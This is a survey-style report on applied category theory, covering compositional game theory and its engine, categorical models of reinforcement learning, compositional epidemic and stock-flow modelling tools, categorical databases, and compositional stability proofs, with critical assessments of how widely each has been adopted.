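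A second program uses one urn for heads and another for tails. The first urn might contain only false balls and the second only true ones, which gives half green and half red. The average value of the bet can range from −£0.50 to £0.50.

The two programs differ, but the ordinary rules for rearranging programs turn one into the other. In the first program, the urn draw can move after the coin toss, because neither depends on the other, and can then be written separately in the heads and tails branches. Once the two draws have different names and each branch has an added unused draw, both draws can move back to the start, which gives the second program. Every step is valid for ordinary random draws, so any theory that keeps all these rules must treat the programs as equal. The standard approach, which represents a program by its set of possible distributions, does distinguish them, but only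 by dropping the rule that independent steps can swap places.

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by labelling the urns. Two draws labelled $a_1$ come from the same urn, while draws labelled $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from different urns. A program becomes a random process with an extra input for the contents of its labelled urns, much as Para gives a neural network an extra input for its weights. The rules for swapping, discarding and branching still hold, but the derivation above fails because a draw keeps its label when it is split between two branches.

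They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those from the standard approach, and can be tighter. If the standard approach analyses the branches of the first program before joining them, it loses the information that both share an urn, so it returns the wider range for the bet. They also prove that their theory cannot be made simpler, because treating any more programs as equal would either confuse different sets of distributions or break the rules for composition.

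The solution is limited to a very small language, with no recursion or functions as data, and to finite sets of outcomes. Each urn gives a single draw, so a program can't learn about an urn by sampling from it repeatedly. Someone also has to decide which uncertainties share a label, and a wrong decision gives wrong bounds. If two unrelated risks share a label, the analysis will look more certain than it should. The number of cases is also a concern, since $n$ labelled true-or-false urns have $2^n$ combinations of draws.

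In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) draw the labels as extra wires and add conditioning, so that a program can take account of observations. They use the same kind of wire for interventions on Pearl's networks. Staton and Zanasi both lead projects funded by ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme that lists imprecise probability as one of the subjects it needs.

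## Games built from smaller games

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) shows how to build games from smaller games using lenses, the two-way maps that also describe backpropagation. Moves go forwards through the game, and payoffs come back. The result is surprising because each player's best choice depends on what the other players choose, so a good move in one part of a game can become a bad one when another part changes.

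### Open games

An open game is a piece of a game with connections to the rest. An open game from $(X, S)$ to $(Y, R)$ consists of:

- a set $\Sigma$ of strategies for the players inside the piece
- a play function $P : \Sigma \times X \to Y$, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move
- a coplay function $C : \Sigma \times X \times R \to S$, which turns the payoff that comes back into a payoff for earlier players
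- a best-response condition, which determines, in each context, which strategies are best replies to which.

A context is a pair $(x, k)$, where $x$ is what has happened so far and $k : Y \to R$ gives the payoff of each possible move. A strategy is an equilibrium in a context if it is a best reply to itself, meaning that no player would gain by changing their own part of it. For any fixed strategy, play and coplay form a lens, so an open game is a family of lenses with an equilibrium condition. The simplest example is a decision, in which one player observes $x$ and picks the move $y$ with the largest $k(y)$.

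Parallel composition represents simultaneous moves. Each player's context comes from holding the other's strategy fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the second player cooperates, the first player's context is "2 for cooperating, 3 for defecting". If the second player defects, it is "0 for cooperating, 1 for defecting". Defecting is better in both contexts, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. A single agent controlling both players would have them cooperate. Two maximisers together therefore don't act as a single maximiser, so an open game needs a more general condition than "maximise the payoff".

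In sequential composition, a game $G$ comes before a game $H$. Strategies $\sigma$ for $G$ and $\tau$ for $H$ form an equilibrium in the context $(x, k)$ when $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of $G$ in the context $(x, k')$ and $\tau$ is an equilibrium of $H$ in the context $(P_G(\sigma, x), k)$, where

$$k'(y) = C_H\big(\tau,\; y,\; k(P_H(\tau, y))\big)$$

The function $k'$ gives the payoff that $G$'s players would receive for each move $y$ if $H$'s players kept to $\tau$.

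Ghani and colleagues show that open games form a symmetric monoidal category. They also show that the assembled games have the same Nash equilibria as the textbook versions, for simultaneous games and for a basic class of sequential ones. To get a category, they must treat open games as equal if their strategies match up one to one. As a result, the prisoner's dilemma counts as equal to a one-player game with four options, one of which is best. They call this a technicality, which a more elaborate kind of category avoids.

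### An empty threat

Suppose a firm is considering whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives both firms −1, or accommodate, which gives both 1. In the diagram, the entrant's move goes both to the incumbent and to the payoff function, and the payoffs flow back to the two decisions. The composition rule gives these results:

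| Entrant's move, incumbent's planned reply to entry | Entrant's context | Incumbent's context | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| in, accommodate | in 1, out 0 | accommodate 1, fight −1 | yes |
| in, fight | in −1, out 0 | accommodate 1, fight −1 | no |
| out, accommodate | in 1, out 0 | 2 either way | no |
| out, fight | in −1, out 0 | 2 either way | yes |

The equilibrium (out, fight) depends on an empty threat. The entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight, but if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would do better to accommodate. (out, fight) still counts as an equilibrium because the rule checks the incumbent's strategy only in the state $P_G(\sigma, x)$ that the entrant's move leads to. When the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets a payoff of 2 whatever it had planned to do.

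Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which here means that the incumbent's reply must be best after every possible move by the entrant. Only (in, accommodate) meets this requirement. The incumbent's decision, taken as a separate open game, already has a best-response condition for each state, but the basic composition rule discards this information. A modeller who wants subgame perfection has to keep the check for every state.

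The threat becomes credible if the incumbent can commit to it in advance. If the incumbent moves first and visibly commits to fighting, the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 2, compared with only 1 if it commits to accommodating. But if the entrant can commit to entering before the incumbent commits, the incumbent does best to accommodate. Committing first is therefore valuable. *Credible Commitments via Open Games*, a proposal from the incentives consultancy 20squares, points out that when a coordinator decides the order of commitments, players have a reason to bribe the coordinator.

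### What composition saves

Composition makes games easier to write and change. A modeller can rewrite one player's payoff rule without touching the rest of the game, as long as the rule's inputs and outputs keep the same types. But the modeller can't solve the pieces separately and then join the solutions. The entrant's decision has no solution of its own, because entering is right only if the incumbent would accommodate rather than fight. The context for $G$ depends on $\tau$, and the context for $H$ depends on $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ and $\tau$ have to be solved for together.

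Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. According to *Symbolic Open Games*, an undated design note, the existing software checks one by taking each strategy in turn, holding the others fixed, and trying every possible move. With ten players who move simultaneously and have ten moves each, this takes about 100 payoff calculations. Searching every combination of moves would mean considering ten billion.

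Ghani and colleagues hoped that algorithms could exploit a game's structure to find equilibria faster. They noted that the known results on how hard equilibria are to find usually concern games without an explicit structure. But every ordinary simultaneous game is also an open game, with its whole payoff table in one box, so a method that is fast for all open games would also have to be fast for the hard cases. Any gain has to come from games whose parts interact only in limited ways.

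Approximate equilibria have a similar limitation. In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) counts a strategy as approximately optimal if it would be optimal for some payoff function within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If each payoff could be off by 0.5, the two might tie, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium to within 0.5. Ghani proves that, for simultaneous games with finitely many moves, the approximate equilibria of the whole game are exactly those obtained by approximating each part.

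For sequential games, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole passes the approximate test in each part, and doubts the converse. A small example shows that the converse fails. Suppose the second game always pays the first player 0 for one move and 1 for another, whatever the final outcome. If the payoffs passed between the games could be off by 0.5, the two moves could tie, and the worse move would pass the test for the first game. But adjusting the payoffs at the end of the whole game can't produce a tie, because they don't affect what the first player receives. Checking the parts separately therefore finds every approximate equilibrium, but may also accept some false ones.

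### Private information and repeated play

The 2016 theory covers neither randomness nor private information. Suppose the entrant doesn't know whether the incumbent is tough, that is, whether it would rather fight than share the market. If the probability that it is tough is $p$, entering is worth $(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-1) = 1 - 2p$ on average, so the entrant should enter only if $p$ is below one half. A game in which players act on beliefs about what they can't see is called a Bayesian game.

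The context must now include the incumbent's type without revealing it to the entrant, and a simple pair $(x, k)$ cannot represent this. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) extends the theory to such cases using optics, which generalise lenses by allowing the forward pass to send hidden information to the backward pass.

Repeating a game can create equilibria that a single round doesn't have. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with probability $\delta$ of another round each time, and each plans to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever. Cooperating is worth $2/(1-\delta)$. Defecting is worth 3 now and 1 in every later round, or $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if $\delta$ is at least one half. Because the plan relies on a threat to punish, it should also be subgame perfect, and here it is. Ghani and colleagues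 say that infinitely repeated games need both subgame perfection and more general ways of composing games. Later work by Ghani, Kupke and others supplied some of these ways of composing games.

### The engine and a staking protocol

The Open Game Engine is an extension of the programming language Haskell in which users define games by composing smaller ones. In *Open Game Engine*, the Cybercat Institute, a research organisation, calls the engine its flagship software. For each decision, the engine reports the player's move, the payoff, and the best move available.

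Cybercat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) uses such an engine to analyse a simplified version of Ethereum's protocol for adding blocks of transactions to its blockchain. In each round, a proposer may add a block to the chain, and two validators vote on which block should be the latest. In the next round, they receive a reward if their choices lie on the chain with the most votes. The engine confirmed that honest behaviour is an equilibrium.

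The second analysis assumes that the previous proposer held a block back and released it late, so the validators see two new blocks with no votes. It is an equilibrium for both validators to vote for the honest block, but it is also an equilibrium for both to vote for the attacker's late block. Choosing at random isn't an equilibrium, because the validators may vote for different blocks and lose their rewards. The protocol's incentives therefore don't ensure that validators reject the late block.

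This weakness is real, but researchers had already described such attacks on an earlier version of Ethereum's protocol, and the analysts built the model to reproduce the problem. It is also easy to see without software, since the protocol pays validators to agree and they can agree on either of two blocks. The model doesn't represent time, so the analysts had to insert the delay by hand. The model shows what validators might do after an attack, but not whether a proposer would gain by attacking. Composition mainly helped by letting the analysts reuse nearly all of the first model in the second.

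### Commercial analyses

20squares used the engine for Manifold Finance, a cryptocurrency company considering a service to let customers reserve future computation on Ethereum at today's price. Bacha, Genovese and Zahn (2023), in *Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services*, report that the service makes sense only if both buyer and seller are risk-averse, a result they acknowledge was already in the earlier paper that proposed the mechanism. They added a calculation, using their model, of how high the fees must be for given levels of risk aversion, which a company would need to set a price.

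In *Auction Simulations under PBS* (2022), 20squares proposed to study the auctions in which specialised builders compete to assemble Ethereum's blocks, including whether a single builder could come to dominate. The team completed a reusable model that checks strategies for several auction formats, but its completion notice doesn't answer that question. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) studied the same market with a different method, which lets players choose among a wide range of strategies, and concluded that Ethereum needs to distribute the profits from ordering transactions more fairly. It also warned that analyses based on a few hand-written strategies can fail to match real behaviour. Any equilibrium checker carries this risk, because the user has to supply the strategies.

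These projects amount to some adoption, but people close to the theory did much of the work. Philipp Zahn, for example, is an author of both the original paper and the Manifold analysis. There are a few other users, such as Jansma, whose *Using the Open Game engine to model MEV* outlines how to use the engine to find profitable orderings of transactions on a currency exchange. The method hasn't become standard in blockchain research. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, published in 2025, three years after the staking model, presents its own framework as the first compositional one for blockchain protocols.

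### Rival solvers

Other software automates more of the analysis. Rain (2025), in *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols*, describes CheckMate, a tool that tests whether a protocol's incentives favour the intended behaviour. CheckMate works on ordinary game trees and allows payoffs to be symbols instead of numbers, so one analysis can cover many possible prices and fees. It can also analyse a game piece by piece, which Rain says makes it possible to handle immense models. Piecewise analysis therefore does not require open games. *Symbolic Open Games* discusses adding automated logical solvers to the engine's equilibrium checks.

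Other programs look for equilibria instead of checking them. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) train a set of strategies alongside the best responses to it, so that those responses can exploit the strategies as little as possible. Martin and Sandholm report better results than earlier methods on several games with continuous choices. The Open Game Engine has no published comparison with ApproxED or CheckMate, so this report grades it as working software that has not yet shown an advantage over a rival.

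### From games to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Many methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from there, with later rewards counting for less. If an action brings a reward of 3 and leads to a state worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9, the new estimate for the current state is $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) expresses this update as an optic. The forward pass moves to the next state, and the backward pass turns that state's value, 10, into 12. Composing the optic with the old estimates gives the new ones.

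*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) extends this to most of the standard algorithms. Categorical cybernetics is the study of two-way processes with an extra input for parameters, such as a network's weights or a player's strategy. Its diagrams make some differences between algorithms easy to see. SARSA uses one policy for both acting and learning, whereas Q-learning has a second policy that it uses only for learning. Suppose the reward is 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state offers two actions with estimated values of 10 and 20. The agent takes the first action to explore. SARSA learns from the action the agent took, so its target is $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$. Q-learning uses the best action, so its target is $3 + 0.9 \times 20 = 21$.

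The 2024 paper describes existing algorithms. It contains no new algorithm or experiment, and it leaves aside whether the algorithms converge. It does settle which steps come from an optic, a structural question the 2022 paper left unclear. The step that improves the estimated values does, but the step that chooses a better policy doesn't. This clarifies the theory but wouldn't help someone train an agent.

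The connection has had practical consequences in the engine. According to Cybercat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), one can turn the equilibrium checker into a learning system by replacing its yes-or-no answer with a payoff and attaching an optimiser that adjusts the strategies. A first version dates from 2019, before there was a theory to explain why it worked. Researchers later combined the engine with RLlib, a standard Python library for reinforcement learning, to study whether pricing algorithms learn to collude.

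The institute also spent six months on a pilot project with a major airline, in which the software learns how to vary ticket prices in response to a competitor. Connecting flights give this market a natural compositional structure, and the institute expects its approach to outperform traditional modelling there, but the post reports no measurements. The learning algorithm has strong convergence guarantees if the competitor's policy is fixed, but few if both airlines learn at once. Even then, the institute says, the method usually works well in practice.

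Composing games doesn't remove the difficulty that when several agents learn at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing because the others are changing. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) presents what it describes as probably the first proof that several Q-learning agents converge in repeated games. It also shows that they can converge to many different outcomes, including high prices that they sustain by punishing price cuts. Cybercat Institute argues that open games at least make such problems no harder, so its modellers can use existing methods. In its view, category theory should bring compositionality to a new area and then "exit the picture".

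### AI agents

The airline project is the closest that open games have come to current AI agents. No published work seems to have used open games to analyse agents based on language models, even though such agents increasingly work in teams and may have conflicting instructions. *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes how a language model plans a workflow and how agents then carry it out. It covers the order of the steps and the messages between agents, but it does not treat the workflows as games or include payoffs or equilibria in its categories. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* builds on the categorical work on reinforcement learning, but it aims to compare the designs of single agents.

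In *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, the Cybercat Institute proposed designing neural networks that would provably act on chosen preferences, whatever they learn. It had no funding for the project when it published the idea. It acknowledged that the guarantee would be only as good as the agent's model of the world, because the agent acts on that model. An agent that wants to avoid harm can still cause harm if it wrongly predicts the effects of its actions.

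## Formal models of real systems assembled from parts

Many AI systems learn a model of the world by training a neural network to predict what they will observe next. What the network learns is spread across its weights, where people can't easily read it. A formal world model is instead an explicit mathematical description of the environment, such as a set of equations for an epidemic or a power grid. It can be just as wrong, but people can inspect its assumptions one at a time and prove what follows from them. Some of the reasoning still stays informal. *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024), from the Topos Institute, a Berkeley research institute that specialises in category theory, points out that people always have to interpret a computer's output and that an explicit model captures only some of their assumptions.

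Applied category theorists have worked mainly on formal models. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) covers partially observable Markov decision processes, which describe an environment that an agent can see only in part and underlie many learned world models. In principle, a learned model could therefore be one component of a larger system, but the theory would allow it to be combined with the other components even if its predictions were inaccurate. There seems to be no published test of a categorical method on a learned world model.

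### Joining two epidemic models

Some epidemiologists draw their models as stock-flow diagrams. Boxes represent stocks, such as the number of infected people, and thick arrows represent flows between them. Thinner arrows, called links, show which stocks affect the rate of each flow. The simplest epidemic model has stocks of susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$) people, with a flow from each to the next:

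$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \frac{I}{t_r} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{t_r}$$

Here $N$ is the total population, $\beta$ is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and $t_r$ is the average length of an infection in days. A separate vaccination model moves a fraction $r_v$ of susceptible people into a vaccinated stock $V$ each day:

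$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -r_v S \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = r_v S$$

To join the models, a modeller declares that $S$ is the same stock in both. The equations for $I$, $R$ and $V$ stay as they were, and the equation for $S$ collects the terms from both models:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N} - r_v S$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are susceptible and 100 are infected, with $\beta = 0.3$, $t_r = 10$ and $r_v = 0.01$. The stocks then change at these rates, in people per day:

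| Stock | Infection model | Vaccination model | Joined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | −27 | −9 | −36 |
| $I$ | +17 | not included | +17 |
| $R$ | +10 | not included | +10 |
| $V$ | not included | +9 | +9 |

Sharing one stock isn't always enough. Suppose the infection model calculates $N$ as $S + I + R$. Once 500 of the 1,000 people have moved to $V$, the model will divide by 500 instead of 1,000, which doubles the infection rate. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets models share population totals as well as stocks, though the modeller still has to notice that the total needs sharing.

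The paper's example joins three models of COVID-19: one of infection and hospital care, one of vaccination, and one of infection without symptoms. The combined model has nine stocks. Vaccinated people can still catch the disease, at a rate that depends on the number of infected people, $I$, so the vaccination model needs access to $I$ as well as $S$.

### From diagrams to equations

The rule that produces the equations is the same for every diagram. If $\varphi_f(x)$ is the rate of flow $f$ when the stocks have values $x$, then each stock $s$ changes at the rate

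$$\frac{dx_s}{dt} = \sum_{f \text{ into } s} \varphi_f(x) \;-\; \sum_{f \text{ out of } s} \varphi_f(x)$$

Baez and colleagues prove that the rule for turning open diagrams into systems of equations is a functor. In an open diagram, some stocks are marked as places where other diagrams can attach, and the resulting equations expose the same variables. Joining two diagrams and then writing down the equations therefore gives the same result as writing down the equations for each diagram and adding the terms for shared stocks. Software can then store a large model as a set of small diagrams, and a specialist can revise one without touching the others.

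The theorem applies to equations, not to their solutions. On its own, the vaccination model halves the susceptible population in 69 days. In the joined model, infection also removes people from $S$, so the population halves sooner, but there is no general way to calculate the halving time from the two separate curves. Libkind and Myers note that one can often derive some, but not always all, of a joined system's behaviours from those of its parts. For example, if every part is at rest and the parts have the same values for the shared stocks, the whole is at rest. But the whole can be at rest even when its parts aren't, as when births add five people a day to a stock and infections remove five.

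### Comparing models as well as joining them

Modellers also need to know when a simpler model can replace a detailed one. In an example from Baez and colleagues, the detailed model has separate stocks for recovered and dead people, and the simpler model combines them into a single "removed" stock. The flow into the combined stock must equal the sum of the two original flows.

In the category of open diagrams, the arrows are the diagrams themselves, and composing arrows means joining diagrams, so the category has no arrows for comparisons between diagrams. A double category has two kinds of arrow, and squares that relate them. Libkind and Myers use one kind for ways of joining systems at their interfaces and the other for comparisons. A square means that a way of joining is compatible with a set of comparisons, so comparisons between the parts combine into a comparison between the wholes.

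Vaccination is compatible with combining the recovered and the dead, because it doesn't depend on either stock. But suppose a third model returns recovered people to $S$ as their immunity wears off. The number who return each day depends on how many people have recovered, which the simpler model no longer records. Using the combined stock instead would make dead people susceptible again.

The maps used to compare systems include simplifications, steady states, possible histories, and the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove stability. Earlier researchers used double categories for systems with designated inputs and outputs. Libkind and Myers do not require these designations, which suits the epidemic model, where a shared stock is neither an input nor an output. Their detailed examples are Petri nets and simple automata, not models of real systems.

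### AlgebraicJulia, StockFlow and CatColab

AlgebraicJulia is a family of packages for the Julia programming language. Its core package, Catlab, implements general categorical constructions, and others apply them to particular kinds of model. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (2022) used AlgebraicJulia to join models drawn as Petri nets and to stratify them, which means splitting each stock by a characteristic such as age. With two age groups, the three stocks of the basic epidemic model become six, and the single infection flow becomes four if infected people in either group can infect people in both. Writing out the stocks and flows by hand soon becomes tedious and error-prone as groups are added.

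In 2022, StockFlow, the AlgebraicJulia package for stock-flow diagrams, could join models but not compare them. It also couldn't enforce the diagram's links, so a programmer could write a flow formula that used a stock with no link to that flow. A related web tool, *ModelCollab*, lets several people draw a diagram together in their browsers. It can extract the equations or a causal loop diagram, a simpler drawing that shows only which quantities raise or lower which others.

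Topos Institute's newer program, CatColab, also runs in a browser. A user picks a "logic", such as stock-flow diagrams or database schemas, and then builds a model within its rules. CatColab keeps simulations and other analyses separate from the model. *CatColab v0.4* (2026) announced notebooks that users can compose, and *CatColab v0.6* (2026), released in June, added the ability to join stock-flow diagrams through shared stocks. StockFlow had offered this four years earlier, but its users had to write Julia code.

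The June version can also simulate any system of differential equations whose terms are polynomials. The epidemic model qualifies if the population $N$ is constant. If $N$ changes, dividing by it produces terms that aren't polynomials, but a user can get around this by adding a variable for $1/N$ with its own equation. CatColab's connection to AlgebraicJulia is still a proof of concept, and agent-based models, which simulate individual people, are planned. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, an undated description of the simulation work, acknowledges that CatColab stores some of the data for these simulations without type-checking it.

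The CatColab team, which has funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, is also exploring how large language models could help write formal models. Ink & Switch's *changing the frame* describes giving a language model public data on airline tickets. Each flight in the data belongs to one direction of a journey, which belongs to a ticket, and each flight also lists its ticket directly. The two routes from flight to ticket should agree, which is an equation between two composites in a category. The language model suggested such rules, and an ordinary type checker tested them against the data. Many but not all of the suggestions passed, so the checker was needed. This is a sensible way to divide the work, though a rule that fits the existing data may not hold for future data.

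### Modelica, Simulink and graphical models

Baez and colleagues complain that existing stock-flow software can't join models, so modellers have to pass data files between them or build a combined model by hand. Some other modelling software can join models. Modelica, a 1997 language for physical systems, joins components by setting some of their shared variables equal and making the flows at each connection sum to zero. An engineer could connect infection and vaccination components to one stock of susceptible people and get the same −27 and −9. Simulink, which control engineers use widely, builds large models from nested blocks, although its signals run in a fixed direction from outputs to inputs.

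Probabilistic graphical models also join parts along shared variables, but they multiply contributions instead of adding them. If one part gives a weight of 2 to "healthy" and 1 to "sick", and another gives them 1 and 3, the joined weights are 2 and 3, or probabilities of 40% and 60%. As with the epidemic equations, writing down the joined model is easy, but calculating its consequences can take a very long time when many variables depend on one another.

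Category theory contributes a proof that joining models along shared variables respects the equations, shared code for several kinds of diagram, and a theory of comparisons that holds for all of them. It did not contribute the joining itself. An engineer deciding whether to switch would want to see the same model built with and without the categorical tools, with errors and hours counted for each. StockFlow works, but Baez and colleagues make no such comparison, so any advantage it has is unmeasured.

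The older software was ahead on units. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that many conventional stock-flow packages already check that units match, which guards against mistakes like his ambiguous "35". *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), which presents the categorical approach to users of those packages, still lists units as future work.

### Who uses the modelling tools

Baez and colleagues' COVID-19 example is a simplified version of a model that Saskatchewan used for daily reporting and planning, and that Canada's public health agency used for weekly reports. They rebuilt it to demonstrate StockFlow, so the official use of the original isn't evidence that health agencies adopted the package. Wolchover found that StockFlow had yet to spread among epidemiologists, but that Nathaniel Osgood, the epidemiological modeller on its team, teaches it to his students.

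Osgood's group is the best-documented user of CatColab. *CatColab for Model Building* (Osgood, 2025) describes a workshop in Saskatoon where two teams of people who had experienced homelessness drew causal loop diagrams of what drives it. Osgood's group planned to use CatColab to find feedback loops in the teams' diagrams, separately and combined. Combining the diagrams can reveal loops that neither contains alone. For example, one team might draw an arrow from losing a job to losing a home, and the other might draw an arrow from losing a home to losing a job.

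Osgood expected CatColab to be perhaps the most important tool for this work. But Osgood helped create StockFlow, and three of the four students already had strong experience of applied category theory, so the project doesn't show that ordinary modellers would choose CatColab. Conventional packages can find feedback loops too. Topos Institute is also adapting AlgebraicJulia for systems engineering with Carnegie Mellon University and the US standards agency NIST, according to its *Collaborative modelling*.

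In climate science, where Baez originally hoped to help, category theorists have made no progress. Wolchover reports that this is partly because climate models already work well enough, even though researchers patch their parts together without mathematical rigour. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist at Tallinn University of Technology, said that when he and his colleagues propose rebuilding a model from first principles, people ask, "how long is it going to take?"

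Baez's experience suggests that this takes a long time. He said in Kimmey's thread that his modelling project took off only after about ten years, when he teamed up with epidemiologists and computer scientists, most of whom knew quite a bit of category theory. Few health departments could put together such a team. The developers are trying to hide the mathematics behind a graphical interface, which is a reasonable plan, and CatColab is their current attempt. The number of people using it outside the developers' circle would be a good test, but Topos Institute's release notes give no user numbers.

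### Conexus and categorical databases

Categorical databases have gone further commercially. They treat a database's schema as a category whose objects are tables and whose morphisms are the columns that link one table to another. The data are a functor that assigns a set of rows to each table. StockFlow stores its diagrams this way, with tables for stocks, flows and links. An ordinary database would check that the ticket number listed for a flight exists, and a categorical schema can also include an equation requiring the flight's ticket to match the ticket for its part of the journey.

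Conexus, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, sells software based on this idea. Its open-source language, CQL, moves data from one schema to another and merges databases with different schemas. *Categorical Data Integration for Computational Science* (2019) explains that CQL can guarantee in advance that a transformation will respect the schema's rules, and can trace where every entry came from.

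Other software can do similar jobs to CQL. *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015), which describes CQL's predecessor, compares the range of problems that predecessor handles to those handled by Clio and Rondo, two earlier tools based on ordinary database theory. *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (2022) reports that CQL's central algorithm is much faster than three previous algorithms for the same categorical construction, and can handle several gigabytes of real data. But CQL's developers knew of no benchmarks for such algorithms except their own. The comparison also covers only categorical algorithms, so it can't tell a customer whether to buy CQL or a conventional product.

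The best-documented customer is Uber, which had let each city build its own data systems and later needed to combine them. *Algebraic Property Graphs* (2019) describes the common data model that Joshua Shinavier of Uber and Ryan Wisnesky of Conexus developed for this. They noticed that Uber's many data formats had the same two building blocks: records, which combine several fields (such as a trip's driver and rider), and choices among alternatives. For 12 formats, translating each one to and from the common model takes 24 one-way translators, while connecting every pair directly would take 132.

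Uber's website carries a 2020 talk by Shinavier on the resulting system, Dragon, so this is real use by a large company. The scale is less clear. Conexus' *Evidence* claims "300,000 databases integrated with linear (not exponential) complexity", but the company's more detailed account, *Uber Data Consolidation*, lists about 284,000 tables and data streams and 7,000 schema files, and a single database can contain many tables. The number of connections needed to link every pair of formats also grows quadratically, not exponentially, and engineers often avoid that growth by using a common format, without any category theory.

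Conexus also says that it uncovered $8 million in hidden data dependencies at Synchrony Financial and more than $50 million in conflicting specifications for oil wells. It does not explain how it calculated either figure and cites no outside check. The company describes such results as mathematical proof, but a proof shows only that data satisfy the rules someone wrote down. If an oil company's rules omit a pressure limit, the data for an unsafe well can pass every check.

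## Proving a whole system safe from proofs about its parts

Engineers who have joined formal models of a system's parts would like to prove the whole system safe without analysing it from scratch. Proving that each part is safe on its own isn't enough, as two equations show:

$$x' = -x + 2y \qquad y' = -y + 2x$$

Here $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. If $y$ stays at zero, $x$ shrinks towards zero, and the same holds with the variables swapped, so each system is stable alone. But adding the equations gives $(x+y)' = x+y$, so the sum grows exponentially. Starting from $x = y = 1$, both variables pass 20 after three units of time. The joined system has eigenvalues 1 and −3, and the positive one makes it unstable.

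If both 2s become 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, and the joined system is stable. The isolated parts behave identically in the two versions, so any proof about them applies equally to both. A useful proof about a part has to include how strongly that part responds to the other.

### Lyapunov functions and the small-gain condition

The usual certificate of stability is a Lyapunov function, which assigns an energy-like number to every state. The number is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in 1892 (Mattenet and Jungers, 2023, *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem*). Lyapunov functions are useful because engineers can check them from the system's equations without solving those equations.

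For the first system alone, $V = x^2$ works, because $V' = -2x^2$. Now let $c$ be the strength of the coupling (2 or 0.5 above) and let $W = y^2$. Since $2cxy$ is never more than $x^2 + c^2y^2$,

$$V' = -2x^2 + 2cxy \;\le\; -V + c^2 W$$

This inequality is a more informative certificate, because it limits how much $y$ can disturb $x$. The second system has a matching one, and adding the two gives

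$$(V + W)' \;\le\; -(1 - c^2)(V + W)$$

With $c = 0.5$, the total falls at a rate of at least 0.75 times its size, so the joined system is stable. With $c = 2$, the right-hand side is positive, so the inequality doesn't establish whether the system is stable.

Control engineers call the requirement $c^2 < 1$ a small-gain condition. If $y$ stays constant, $x$ settles at $cy$, so $c$ is the gain of each part. A disturbance that travels once round the loop comes back multiplied by $c^2$, so it dies out if $c^2 < 1$.

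The condition can reject stable systems. Suppose the second equation is $y' = -y - 2x$. The gains are still 2, but the eigenvalues are now $-1 \pm 2i$, whose negative real part makes the system spiral in to zero. Each part's certificate records the size of its response but not the sign, so the certificates don't show that the two influences cancel. Analyzing the whole system would give $(V+W)' = -2(V+W)$.

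### Promises that depend on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning applies the same idea to safety limits. Each part is guaranteed to stay within its limit as long as its surroundings stay within theirs. With a coupling of 0.5, $x$ stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there and $y$ stays in the same range. This is because at $x = 1$, $x$ changes at a rate of at most $-1 + 0.5$, so it can't go higher. The same holds with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Each guarantee relies on the other, but the reasoning is sound because neither variable can be the first to leave the range.

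With a coupling of 2, if $y$ stays within 1, the first system is guaranteed only to stay within 2. The second is then guaranteed only to stay within 4, so the bound proved for $y$ is always looser than the bound assumed.

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) credit Amir Pnueli with formulating assume-guarantee reasoning in 1985 and show that it has the structure of a lens. The forward map takes the system's state to its output, and the backward map takes its state and an input to its next state. A certificate requires the forward map to take every safe state to an output that meets the guarantee, and the backward map to take every safe state and acceptable input to another safe state.

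The wiring between the parts is also a lens, and engineers can certify it separately. They must check that the parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply what each part assumes, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that certified parts joined by certified wiring form a certified system, and that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to any detailed model it correctly simplifies.

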